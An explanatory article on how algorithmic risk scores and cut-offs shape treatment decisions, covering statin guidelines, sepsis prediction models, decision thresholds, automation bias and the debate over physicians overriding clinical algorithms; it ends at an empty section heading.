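# Physician oversight of algorithmic risk categories in treatment decisions

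## How a risk score becomes a category and a treatment decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations (regulators have their own legal definitions). Some of it only warns of drug interactions. Other tools compute a score from a patient's data and use fixed cutoffs to assign the patient a risk label, such as low, medium or high. A physician then reviews the label and decides on treatment. Doctors use such tools when they consider statins for people at risk of a heart attack, antibiotics for suspected sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and hormone therapy for men with prostate cancer. People disagree about how much weight the label should have relative to the physician's own judgement, and about who should be held responsible when the treatment was wrong. Part of the disagreement is about what a label such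 as "high risk" contains, because other people have made several decisions about the patient before the physician sees it.

### From data to prescription

Suppose a doctor is considering whether to offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to a 58-year-old woman with no history of heart disease and an LDL cholesterol of 140 mg/dL. In the United States, the doctor would now enter her age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and kidney function into the PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023. The equations give her probability of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, which in this example is 4.6%.

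The developer of a risk score chooses which event to predict, whose records to learn from, and which facts about a patient to use. PREVENT replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013. Its developers used data from about 3 million people, compared with about 25,000 for the older equations, and they dropped race as an input and added kidney function. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey et al., 2026) compared the two sets of equations in 6,098 adults over a median of ten years. Both ranked people by risk about equally well. They differed in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk will have the event. For every 100 heart attacks and strokes that the old equations predicted, 50 to 64 occurred, depending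 on the risk category. For PREVENT, the figure was 81 to 115. When the old equations gave someone in that cohort a 20% risk, the actual risk was therefore closer to 10 to 13%.

A different group, a guideline committee of the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and other societies, chose the cut-offs for statins. Khan and Eaton summarise the committee's 2026 advice in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* as follows.

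| Ten-year risk | Category | Advice on statins |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Low | Emphasise lifestyle; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30–59 with high LDL or high 30-year risk |
| 3% to below 5% | Borderline | Consider a moderate-intensity statin after discussion and a look at other risk factors |
| 5% to below 10% | Intermediate | Start a statin of at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | High | Start a high-intensity statin |

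At 4.6%, the woman's risk is "borderline" and the advice is to discuss treatment. At 5.1%, it would be "intermediate" and the advice would be to start the drug, although the difference is only one event in 200 people. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) point out that using any category means treating everyone in it as having the same risk, and separating people whose nearly equal risks fall on either side of the line. They accept categories where staff must act fast, as in emergency medicine, but prefer the plain percentage where doctor and patient have time to talk.

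The older guideline would probably have recommended a statin for the same woman. PREVENT estimates are generally 40 to 50% lower than the old ones, so her earlier score would have been around 8 or 9%, above the 7.5% at which that guideline advised a statin. In the cohort that Saldivar Murphy and colleagues studied, 448 people, like her, moved from intermediate to borderline risk, and 20 of them (4.5%) had a heart attack or stroke. The new equations and cut-offs alone moved 29.4% of participants to a different category. The full version of PREVENT, which adds a urine test, a blood-sugar measure and a neighbourhood deprivation index, put 50.4% of the cohort above the threshold for a statin, compared with 54.0% for the basic version.

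The doctor and the patient still decide on the prescription. Under the guideline, the doctor calculates the risk, then personalises it with facts the equations leave out, such as a family history of early heart disease or preeclampsia in a past pregnancy. If the decision is still uncertain, the doctor can reclassify the patient with a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries. Among borderline-risk participants in the cohort, 2.4% of those with no calcium had an event within ten years, against 8.4% of those with a calcium score of 100 or more. The literature calls it an override when a doctor departs from the tool's category or recommendation. This woman's doctor has hardly anything to override, because the borderline label comes with advice to use judgement, but the doctor of a patient labelled "high" does.

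In hospitals, the cut-off is often chosen locally. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the company whose electronic record many American hospitals use, scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis. Epic chose what the model should predict. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version was trained on each hospital's own past data using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition. That choice affects who counts as a case. When Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied Sepsis-3 to hospital records in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they counted a patient as a case only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis were left out.

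Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If all four had aimed for that sensitivity, a patient with a score of 30 would have set off an alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Atlanta. Someone in each hospital therefore has to choose a cut-off. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes one way to do this, used in a programme called PREDICT. The technical staff give the clinical team a table showing the number of alerts, the share of alerts that are correct and the share of cases caught at several possible cut-offs, and the clinicians choose among them.

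### What a cut-off assumes

Lowering the cut-off catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. Choosing a cut-off therefore requires a view, stated or unstated, of how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

Developers often let a statistical formula choose the cut-off, which hides the judgment about the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms but doesn't remove it. *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* applied two common formulas to the same data and the same model, which predicts death in intensive care. Youden's index, which weighs sensitivity and specificity equally, put the cut-off at a 2.1% risk of death. At that cut-off, the model had a sensitivity of 85.7% and raised an alarm on 29% of patient-days. The F1 score, which balances sensitivity against the share of alarms that are correct, put the cut-off at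 20%. At that cut-off, sensitivity was 43.7%, with alarms on 4.5% of patient-days. Neither formula accounts for how much harm a missed death or a needless alarm does.

Wynants and colleagues show how to choose a cut-off by explicitly weighing the harms of each outcome, using ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant before surgery. They score each outcome by the percentage of women who would die or suffer severe complications: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that is found and treated, 5 for an unneeded operation on a benign tumour, and 0 for correctly leaving a benign tumour alone. Finding a cancer is then worth 95 − 15 = 80, sixteen times the harm of an unneeded operation, and the best cut-off is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. A formula that minimises the number of wrong classifications gave 31%, but it assumes that a missed cancer and an unneeded operation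 are equally bad, which few patients would accept. At 6% the model misses about 2 cancers in 100, and at 31% it misses 12. However, specificity is 61% at the lower cut-off and 85% at the higher one, so the lower cut-off would send many more women with benign tumours to surgery. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that their harm scores are rough estimates, and a health system with long waiting lists might reasonably count a false alarm as worse than they do.

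### When "high risk" means treat

Suppose a tool screens 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will have an event that a drug might prevent. The tool flags 80% of the patients who will have the event (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Will have the event | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged "high risk" | 400 | 1,425 | 1,825 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,075 | 8,175 |
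| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,825 patients labeled "high risk", 400 will have the event, so the tool's positive predictive value is 22%. Among the other patients, the rate is about 1.2%. A flagged patient is therefore some eighteen times as likely to have the event as an unflagged one, but nearly four in five flagged patients will not have it. Because the event is rare, the 15% of patients flagged in the large group without the event outnumber the 80% flagged in the small group with it. Real tools show the same pattern. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the Epic model's positive predictive value ranged from 13 to 26% across the four systems.

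Whether a 22% risk justifies a drug depends on the drug. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the general answer in 1980, in a model that *The threshold model revisited* restates. Let *p* be the probability that the patient will have the event. Treating brings a benefit if the patient needed it, which has probability *p*, and a harm if the patient did not, which has probability 1 − *p*. Treatment does more good than not treating when *p* × benefit is greater than (1 − *p*) × harm. Solving for *p* gives the treatment threshold:

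treatment threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here, "harm" means the harm of treating a patient who does not need treatment, and "benefit" means the benefit of treating one who does. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The patients flagged as "high risk" have a 22% risk, which is above the threshold, so treatment is justified. If the benefit is only three times the harm, because the drug is more toxic or less effective, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. The same patients are still labeled "high risk", but their risk is now below the threshold and treatment is not justified.

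If each needless treatment counts as one unit of harm, treating everyone who carries the label causes 1,425 units of harm. With a ninefold benefit, it also produces 400 × 9 = 3,600 units of benefit, which far outweighs the harm. With a threefold benefit, it produces only 1,200, so the patients as a group would have been better off without the drug. However, the 22% risk is an average. Some flagged patients have risks well above 25% and would still benefit, but a physician who sees only the label cannot tell which.

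The positive predictive value also depends on how common the event is where the tool is used. In a clinic where 200 of 10,000 patients will have the event, the tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 1,630 patients, of whom 160 will have the event. The positive predictive value drops to 9.8%, just under the 10% threshold, so even the safer drug no longer has a net benefit on average for flagged patients.

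The formula also shows how much worse a given cut-off assumes untreated disease to be than unnecessary treatment. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which makes sense only for someone who thinks leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating unnecessarily. The statin guideline recommends treatment from 5%. Whatever the committee's reasoning, a patient who dreads muscle pain or daily pills, and who would put the ratio at 10 to 1, has a personal threshold of about 9%. *Decision curve analysis revisited* says the ratio is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. Expert bodies disagree about it too. Wynants and colleagues recall that the American cardiology societies lowered their statin thresholds in 2013 and that the US Preventive Services Task Force then set a higher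 one.

### Risk, diagnosis and response to treatment

So far, "benefit" has meant a single number that applies to every patient who needs the drug. This is a strong assumption, and how well it holds depends on what the tool predicts.

A predicted risk, like the woman's 4.6%, is the probability of a future event under ordinary care. A diagnosis concerns the patient's present condition. For example, ADNEX estimates whether a tumour is already malignant, and electrocardiograph software may report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A predicted response to treatment compares one patient's risk with the drug to the same patient's risk without it. Only this comparison directly predicts whether the drug will help, because a risk estimate gives just one of these two risks, and a diagnosis points to drugs that helped other people with the same condition on average.

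If a drug lowers one patient's risk from 30% to 29% and another's from 12% to 6%, a tool that ranks by risk puts the first patient ahead, even though the second stands to gain six times as much. For a patient in whom the drug has no effect, the benefit is zero and the treatment threshold is harm / (harm + 0), or 100%, so no risk score would justify treatment.

Treating by risk is still often sensible. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, those at highest risk benefit most. Intensive blood pressure control reduced cardiovascular risk by 25% in SPRINT, a large randomised trial that *The High-benefit Approach* re-examines. A uniform 25% cut would lower one patient's risk from 20% to 15%, a drop of five percentage points, and another's from 4% to 3%, a drop of one. The approach fails where the proportion varies from patient to patient. *Evaluating treatment benefit predictors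 using observational data* notes that guidance that puts high-risk patients first assumes those patients also benefit most.

*Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility* estimates how well risk stands in for benefit when doctors prescribe statins in China. To prevent one cardiovascular event, doctors would have to treat 22 people with both high risk and high predicted benefit, compared with 26 people with high predicted benefit only and 33 with high risk only. Risk was therefore a usable basis for choosing whom to treat, but a worse one than predicted benefit. These results come from a model, and no trial has compared cardiovascular events under the two approaches.

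Predictions of response are also harder to check than risk estimates. Researchers can test a risk estimate by counting how many patients later have the event, but they cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug. For that reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* distinguishes prognostic markers, which are associated with a better or worse outcome whatever the therapy, from predictive markers, which identify patients who gain more from a particular therapy. Showing that a marker is predictive requires evidence, ideally from a randomised comparison, that the treatment effect differs between patients with and without the marker. Most tools that sort patients into risk categories lack such evidence, and a label such as "high risk" does not imply it.

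ArteraAI, a commercial test, analyses digitised biopsy slides from men with prostate cancer and gives both a ten-year risk of metastasis and a yes-or-no prediction of benefit from short-term hormone therapy. Wegener, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy*, followed its use in 200 Australian men with intermediate-risk disease. The test predicted benefit for 30 of them. The standard risk grouping did not help predict which men these would be, as the share was 14% in the favourable group and 15% in the unfavourable one.

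Of the 30 men with a predicted benefit, 17 went without the therapy. Their choices largely followed their risk of metastasis. Among those whose risk was under 3%, 12 of 13 declined, while 12 of the 17 at higher risk accepted. Wegener and colleagues conclude that doctors and patients rely on the risk when the two outputs conflict. That may be reasonable, since even an effective drug can lower a 2.5% risk by at most 2.5 percentage points, and hormone therapy has side effects. The trial had no control group and has not yet reported how the men fared, so it shows how people use the two outputs but not whether they use them well. Two of its investigators work for ArteraAI.

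### How a physician's review can go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking. A doctor shows this bias if they read "high risk" and start a statin without noticing that a nurse typed in another patient's cholesterol.

A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners that the patients did not need. An omission error is failing to act because the tool raised no alarm. *Deciding with the machine* gives the example of a new nurse who notices a patient getting slightly worse but puts off telling anyone because the system has not flagged anything. In the population of 10,000 above, 100 of the 500 events fall among patients without a flag, so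 clinicians who took the lack of a flag as reassurance would be wrong about one in five of the people who most needed attention.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe in a simulated system, told them that its alerts were occasionally wrong, and gave them a drug reference to check against. Each scenario contained one dangerous prescription. Without any alerts, the students missed it in 49% of scenarios; when alerts were on but failed to flag it, they missed it in 78%. When an alert wrongly flagged a safe medicine, they left it out in 64% of scenarios, against 7% without alerts. Most of the students had never trained on such a system, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experienced physicians.

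Under-reliance, the opposite fault, is giving a tool's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. It is easily mistaken for good sense because most alarms for a rare condition are false. At MetroHealth, about 2% of patients had sepsis. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, an alert from the Epic model raised a patient's chance of having it to 20%. A nurse who dismissed every alert by reflex would be right four times in five, but would be ignoring a tenfold rise in the patient's risk. How far the nurse's or doctor's own examination should then change the 20% estimate depends on the likelihood ratio of each finding, which measures how much that finding multiplies the odds of sepsis.

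## The case for leaving the treatment decision with the physician

Medical associations and some bioethicists hold that a doctor should treat the risk category an algorithm assigns as one more piece of evidence and make the final treatment decision. The associations have an interest in this view, since their members' work and standing depend on it. This calls for close scrutiny of their arguments, but the arguments may still be right.

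### What the professional bodies reserve to the physician

The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), a federation of national medical associations, takes the strictest position. Its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, "before they shape clinical care", a principle it calls "physician-in-the-loop". The physician must always have final responsibility for "diagnosis, indication, and therapy", where an indication is the reason for giving a particular treatment. The doctor of the woman with a 4.6% cardiovascular risk would therefore be responsible for accepting the estimate, for judging whether it is a reason to give a statin, and for the prescription.

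Requiring a physician to review every output is very demanding if taken literally. A sepsis model affects care even when it raises no alarm, because staff then turn to other patients, and no physician looks at those scores. The World Medical Association accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, under human accountability, but does not explain how this fits with the review requirement.

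The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in the United States, has taken several positions in 2026 that differ in what they reserve for physicians. In June, it adopted policies describing AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. One resolution, quoted in *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), calls for laws requiring that doctors' AI tools "be used at the direction of the treating physician". Another, submitted in March, asked the AMA to draft model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing.

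The association's August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), is looser. The AMA says it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today, but it reserves for them the work of integrating the evidence, balancing competing risks and making decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Physicians would also help define which responsibilities they should keep and which ones other staff, patients or technology can safely support.

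In the autumn, the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* (2026) announced a policy against licensing AI as a physician. That same autumn, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reported on the association's framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out a series of steps on its own. If evidence can earn clinical authority, part of the AMA's objection to autonomous decisions concerns what developers have proved so far, and could weaken as they prove more. Its objection to licensing AI, though, looks more like a matter of principle.

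Medical regulators write mostly about doctors' duties. In *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* (2024), the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) tells practitioners that they remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and that they must apply human judgement to any AI output. Official approval of the tool does not change these duties. They bind the doctor but do not stop a hospital from making it slow or awkward to override the tool.

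### The doctor has information the tool lacks

A tool can use only the inputs that its developer chose and that someone recorded. The doctor may know that a patient stopped taking his tablets a month ago, or may notice that he looks much sicker than his chart suggests. This justifies giving the doctor the final decision only if such facts help predict the outcome even after the tool's inputs are taken into account, and if doctors weigh them well enough to correct more errors than they introduce.

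The economists Michael Ribers and Hannes Ullrich compared doctors' antibiotic prescribing in Denmark with an algorithm's predictions. When a patient has symptoms of a urinary tract infection, a general practitioner can send a urine sample to a laboratory, but the culture takes days, so the doctor often has to decide on antibiotics before knowing whether bacteria are present. Ribers and Ullrich linked laboratory results to administrative records, such as patients' past prescriptions, and trained an algorithm to predict what the culture would find. They then judged the doctor's choice and the algorithm's prediction against the same laboratory result. The comparison is unusually clean because the laboratory reports a result whether or not the doctor prescribed.

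In *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019), they simulated a policy that delayed antibiotics for some patients until the result was known and gave them to others at once, according to predicted risk. It reduced antibiotic use by 7.42% without reducing the number of bacterial infections treated. In *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* (2024), they asked whether the algorithm could simply take over, and found that full automation did not improve on the doctors' decisions. Dividing the decisions did better. The algorithm decided for patients whose predicted risk was clearly low or clearly high, and doctors decided for those in between. This cut overprescribing by 20.3%. (The two percentages have different bases, the first being all antibiotic use and the second only prescriptions that were inefficient.)

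The doctors had diagnostic information that the algorithm lacked. A general practitioner can ask about symptoms, dip a test strip in the urine or look at a sample under a microscope. A hypothetical example shows why these findings matter most for patients with a mid-range predicted risk. Suppose a doctor prescribes when the probability of infection is above 50%, and a positive strip multiplies the odds by four while a negative one divides them by four. For a patient with a predicted risk of 40%, the strip moves the probability to 73% or 14%, so the result determines whether the doctor prescribes. For a patient at 5%, even a positive strip raises the probability to only 17%, and the doctor still would not prescribe.

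The Danish results therefore support leaving the decision with the physician when the prediction is uncertain, and count against it when the prediction is clear. They come from simulations, which assume that doctors would go on deciding as before once software had taken over the clear cases. The doctors' advantage also depends on what practices record, since a developer could use strip results as an input if practices entered them in a database. This advantage varies among doctors. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020), Ribers and Ullrich estimated large differences between physicians in skill at diagnosing bacterial infections.

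### Treatment depends on what the patient values

Even a doctor who knows no more about a patient's risk than the tool's output still has to find out what the patient wants, because a label such as "high risk" does not reflect how much risk that patient would accept before choosing treatment.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) base their case on three questions from Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher of medicine: what can be wrong with the patient, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software now helps with the first two. In their view, the third requires practical wisdom because the answer combines the evidence with the patient's values and circumstances. They accept that doctors have a duty to consult a tool that reduces errors, and that ignoring it without a reason would be a professional failing. But they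 deny that greater accuracy creates a duty to defer to the tool, since an accurate prediction does not determine which outcome is worth pursuing.

This argument works only where patients' values differ enough to change the treatment and doctors learn those values and act on them. It is strong for statins and for hormone therapy in prostate cancer, where reasonable people disagree about whether a small benefit is worth the side effects, but weak for an unconscious patient with suspected septic shock, who cannot be asked and almost certainly wants to survive.

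Doctors may also put their own values in place of the patient's. Ribers and Ullrich's 2020 paper estimated that Danish physicians varied widely in how they traded off curing the patient in front of them against adding to antibiotic resistance. Two patients with the same symptoms and the same wishes could leave with different prescriptions because their doctors had different priorities. (The patient's wishes cannot fully settle this case either, because resistance harms other people.)

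A rival remedy is to design tools that take the individual patient's values into account. Rosalind McDougall proposed this in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), objecting to tools such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments without regard to those values. If this worked, a tool could recommend no statin to a patient who had set her own threshold at 9%, and the lack of values in today's categories would be a design fault. Defenders of the physician's role would reply that many patients arrive without settled values to enter and work them out by talking to someone. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on there being time for the conversation.

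People who base the case mainly on values disagree about how far the patient's authority extends. The WMA wants patients to be able, where feasible, to refuse AI-mediated care and ask for a human-only assessment. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that consent to treatment should not let patients limit the doctor's choice of diagnostic and decision-support tools. A patient who wants her doctor to ignore the risk score would have a claim under the WMA's statement but not under their framework.

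### The patient needs someone to question

When a patient asks why her risk is so high, her doctor may find a data-entry error that someone who read only the risk category would have missed. The World Medical Association wants patients to have understandable explanations of how AI contributes to their care, and a right to dispute recommendations they believe are wrong.

Whether a doctor can meet this demand depends on the tool. With PREVENT, the doctor can enter a lower blood pressure and show the patient how her risk would change. With a model that reads biopsy slides, the doctor may be unable to say what in the image produced the result. Omeljančiuk and colleagues ask for less in such cases. They say the doctor should know how the tool performed in validation, where it tends to fail, and which populations its training data came from. For tools that recommend treatment, they say the doctor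 should also know the assumptions behind the numbers. This information helps the doctor tell the patient how far to trust the result, but it doesn't explain why she got it. For example, a predicted reduction in risk may assume that the patient takes every dose, and a doctor who knows that she won't can tell her the figure is too optimistic.

The argument also depends on doctors being better than software at deciding treatment. Omeljančiuk and colleagues concede that patients may find a clinical chatbot more empathic than a human clinician, but regard its attentiveness as simulated because the system has no obligations to the patient. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports a blunter appeal to intuition from John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, who asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Some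 patients might, particularly if the alternative is a long wait. If software can answer questions clearly and patiently, the doctor's contribution is to take responsibility for the answer.

### A licensed person must be answerable

A doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose the right to practise, and must explain the decision if the patient or a licensing board asks. Software has no licence to lose and cannot feel shame. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires an agent who understands moral norms, acts consciously and can take responsibility, and that current AI systems meet none of these conditions. They conclude that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to the tool.

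Hospitals and developers also consist of people and can answer for harm, so the responsibility does not have to fall on the treating physician. The World Medical Association itself says that legal liability should be shared in proportion to each party's role. The argument for leaving the decision with the physician therefore depends on the further premise that patients are safer or better respected when the person who answers for a decision is the one who made it at the bedside.

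Omeljančiuk and colleagues point out that holding clinicians accountable makes little sense if they cannot decline a recommendation. They adopt the term "responsibility choreography" for arrangements in which clinicians are still blamed for decisions they no longer have the power to make. They also respond to the objection that responsibility in a hospital has always been spread across teams. A colleague, they argue, can explain what she contributed and others can challenge it, but nobody may be able to reconstruct why an opaque tool gave the result it did. If they are right, the more opaque the tool, the less fair it is to hold the doctor responsible for following it. Opacity also makes it harder for the doctor to know when to override the tool.

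### Is the output a colleague's opinion or a test result?

Suppose a doctor believes a patient has a serious infection and wants to start antibiotics, but an opaque tool rates the patient as low risk. How much should the doctor's confidence fall? Philosophers have approached this question through work on peer disagreement, where equally informed and competent people reach different conclusions. Some hold that both sides should adjust their views towards each other's, and others that each may stand firm if they reasoned well.

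In *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare* (2020), Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens argue that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque algorithm is in a worse position than one who disagrees with a colleague. Two doctors can compare their reasons, and one may discover that the other overlooked a test or knows of a relevant study. The doctor can't tell whether an opaque algorithm has found a real pattern or made a mistake. Grote and Berens worry that this uncertainty undermines clinicians' authority, and that doctors may defer to the algorithm to protect themselves.

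In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a practical rule for letting AI take over some of the work of a second opinion. If the AI's output agrees with the physician in charge, the physician can go ahead. If it disagrees, the physician asks a human colleague. This saves colleagues' time and still gives the physician someone to exchange reasons with when the AI disagrees.

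A rule that sends cases to a colleague only when the doctor and the tool disagree is less safe if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the doctor gets a yes-or-no diagnosis wrong in 20% of cases and the tool in 15%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 3% of cases. They disagree in 29%, which go to a colleague, and about 4% of the diagnoses they agree on are wrong. Now suppose both are wrong in 10% of cases because they rely on the same misleading entry in the chart. Disagreements fall to 15%, so the rule looks more efficient, but about 12% of the agreed diagnoses, which no colleague reviews, are wrong.

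Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* (2022), a reply to Kempt and Nagel, that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, so that agreement needs justifying as well as disagreement. Later work gives this some support. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that uncritical acceptance of a confirming output produces errors in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Explanations of the output did little to reduce the problem.

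One could instead treat the output like a laboratory result. Few doctors could explain the chemistry of every blood test they order, but they trust the tests because they know how reliable the results are. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable process can likewise justify believing an algorithm's output even when nobody can follow its inner workings. They add that a doctor also needs ethical grounds to act on that output. On this account, opacity is a smaller problem than Grote and Berens suppose, but the doctor needs good evidence that the tool is reliable for patients like the one being treated.

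A model that reads a biopsy slide gives the doctor new information, much as a blood test does, but a risk score built from age, blood pressure and cholesterol mostly combines facts the doctor has already seen. A doctor who forms an opinion from those facts and then adjusts it for the score, as if the score were a new test, counts the same facts twice. Such a score is closer to a worked calculation than to an independent test or a colleague who can be questioned, and the doctor should check it for wrong inputs and missing facts.

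Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel warn in "I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor" (2022) that decision-support systems can shift the burden of proof onto the physician. If a hospital asks for a written reason only when a doctor departs from the tool's risk category, it in effect gives that category more weight than the doctor's judgment, even if its policy says that the physician decides.

### A right that doctors may not use

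The main objection to this view is that doctors may have the right to decide but seldom exercise it. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes how this could happen to pathologists who use AI to classify bone marrow cells. They work under time pressure, the task is demanding, and an approved system carries authority. As the system takes over routine slides, pathologists get less practice at the skill they need to spot its mistakes. Hospitals often buy such systems because they are short of experts, so the hospitals that most need the tool may be least able to check it. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment were free to ignore the alerts, but many followed wrong ones.

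Defenders of physician authority largely accept this, but reply that physicians must also have the conditions they need to use that authority. The American Medical Informatics Association says that a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard unless people with the relevant expertise have the power to act at the right points. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want departing from an output to be as easy as accepting it, which would rule out screens that move on automatically after acceptance but require a justification for disagreement. They also want hospitals to protect doctors from penalties for justified departures, and they argue that warning doctors about over-reliance does not protect them from it. The WMA also calls for regular practice without the tool, so that doctors keep the skills they would need to overrule it.

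Meeting these conditions takes a lot of physicians' time. For the tool that flags 1,825 of 10,000 patients, reviewing the flagged patients at five minutes each takes about 152 hours. Reviewing all 10,000, as the WMA's principle seems to require, takes about 833 hours. If a hospital reviews only the flagged patients, no physician reviews the 100 cases the tool missed. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that an institution's demands must yield when they undermine the clinician's ability to exercise judgement, but they do not say which other care should lose the staff time.

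The reply also turns a claim about who should decide into one about working conditions, which hospitals can check. The WMA recommends tracking AI recommendations alongside doctors' final decisions. Comparing how often doctors override the category when it is wrong and when it is right would be more informative than the overall override rate. If the two rates are about the same, the physician's final say is not correcting the tool's errors. A low overall rate would not by itself show that doctors had stopped thinking, since a good tool should seldom need overriding.

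## The case for following the category unless there is a specific reason not to

If a good tool seldom needs overriding, doctors could follow its category unless they can name a specific reason not to. They would still sign the prescription, but would have to defend their decision only when it departed from the category. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel warned against this shift in the burden of proof. Supporters welcome it because, in many studies, experts who adjusted a formula's predictions case by case tended to make them worse.

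### Meehl, formulas and broken legs

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a psychiatric patient would recover. In every study the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though many of the formulas were crude. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface to Meehl's book, which cites a count of 136 such studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the expert. Roughly half were ties, so the formula's advantage is often lower cost rather than greater accuracy.

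Meehl allowed for exceptions. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend learns that he broke his leg this morning. The friend should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is easy to verify, almost certainly rules out the trip, and is too rare an event for the formula's data to reflect. In medicine, a severe past reaction to the recommended drug would similarly justify departing from the recommendation.

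In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula identify too many of these exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct. In one study they reviewed, a rule based on psychological tests was right about progressive brain dysfunction in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians working from the same tests were right in 58%. When they also saw the rule's result, they were right in 75%, still less often than the rule alone.

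This can happen even when there is a sensible reason behind every override. Take a tool that is right about 800 patients in 1,000 and wrong about 200. Suppose the doctor overrides it whenever a patient shows a warning sign that the tool ignores, and that 40% of the patients the tool gets wrong have this sign, against 15% of those it gets right. The sign is real evidence of an error. But the doctor corrects 80 mistakes (40% of 200) and introduces 120 (15% of 800), so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. With a yes-or-no prediction, overrides raise accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases where the doctor makes one. The more accurate the tool, the stronger the reason has to be. (If a missed case does more harm than a needless treatment, a weaker reason can justify adding treatment, and it takes a stronger one to withhold it.)

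Researchers tested the idea on treatment itself with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies between patients, and doctors adjust it after a blood test called the INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots. *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy* describes software that a Danish hospital used for patients who joined between 2002 and 2004. After each test, the software suggested a dose and a date for the next test. Leon Poller and colleagues ran a much larger trial, published in 2008, in which either software or experienced staff chose the doses of more than 13,000 patients in 13 countries. The software kept patients' INR in the target range somewhat more of the time, but the overall difference in bleeding and clotting events was not statistically significant.

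Warfarin dosing suits a formula unusually well because the next INR soon shows whether the last dose was right, whereas physicians can't find out as quickly whether a patient with a 10% ten-year cardiovascular risk needed a statin.

### Did doctors who departed from a stroke score know better?

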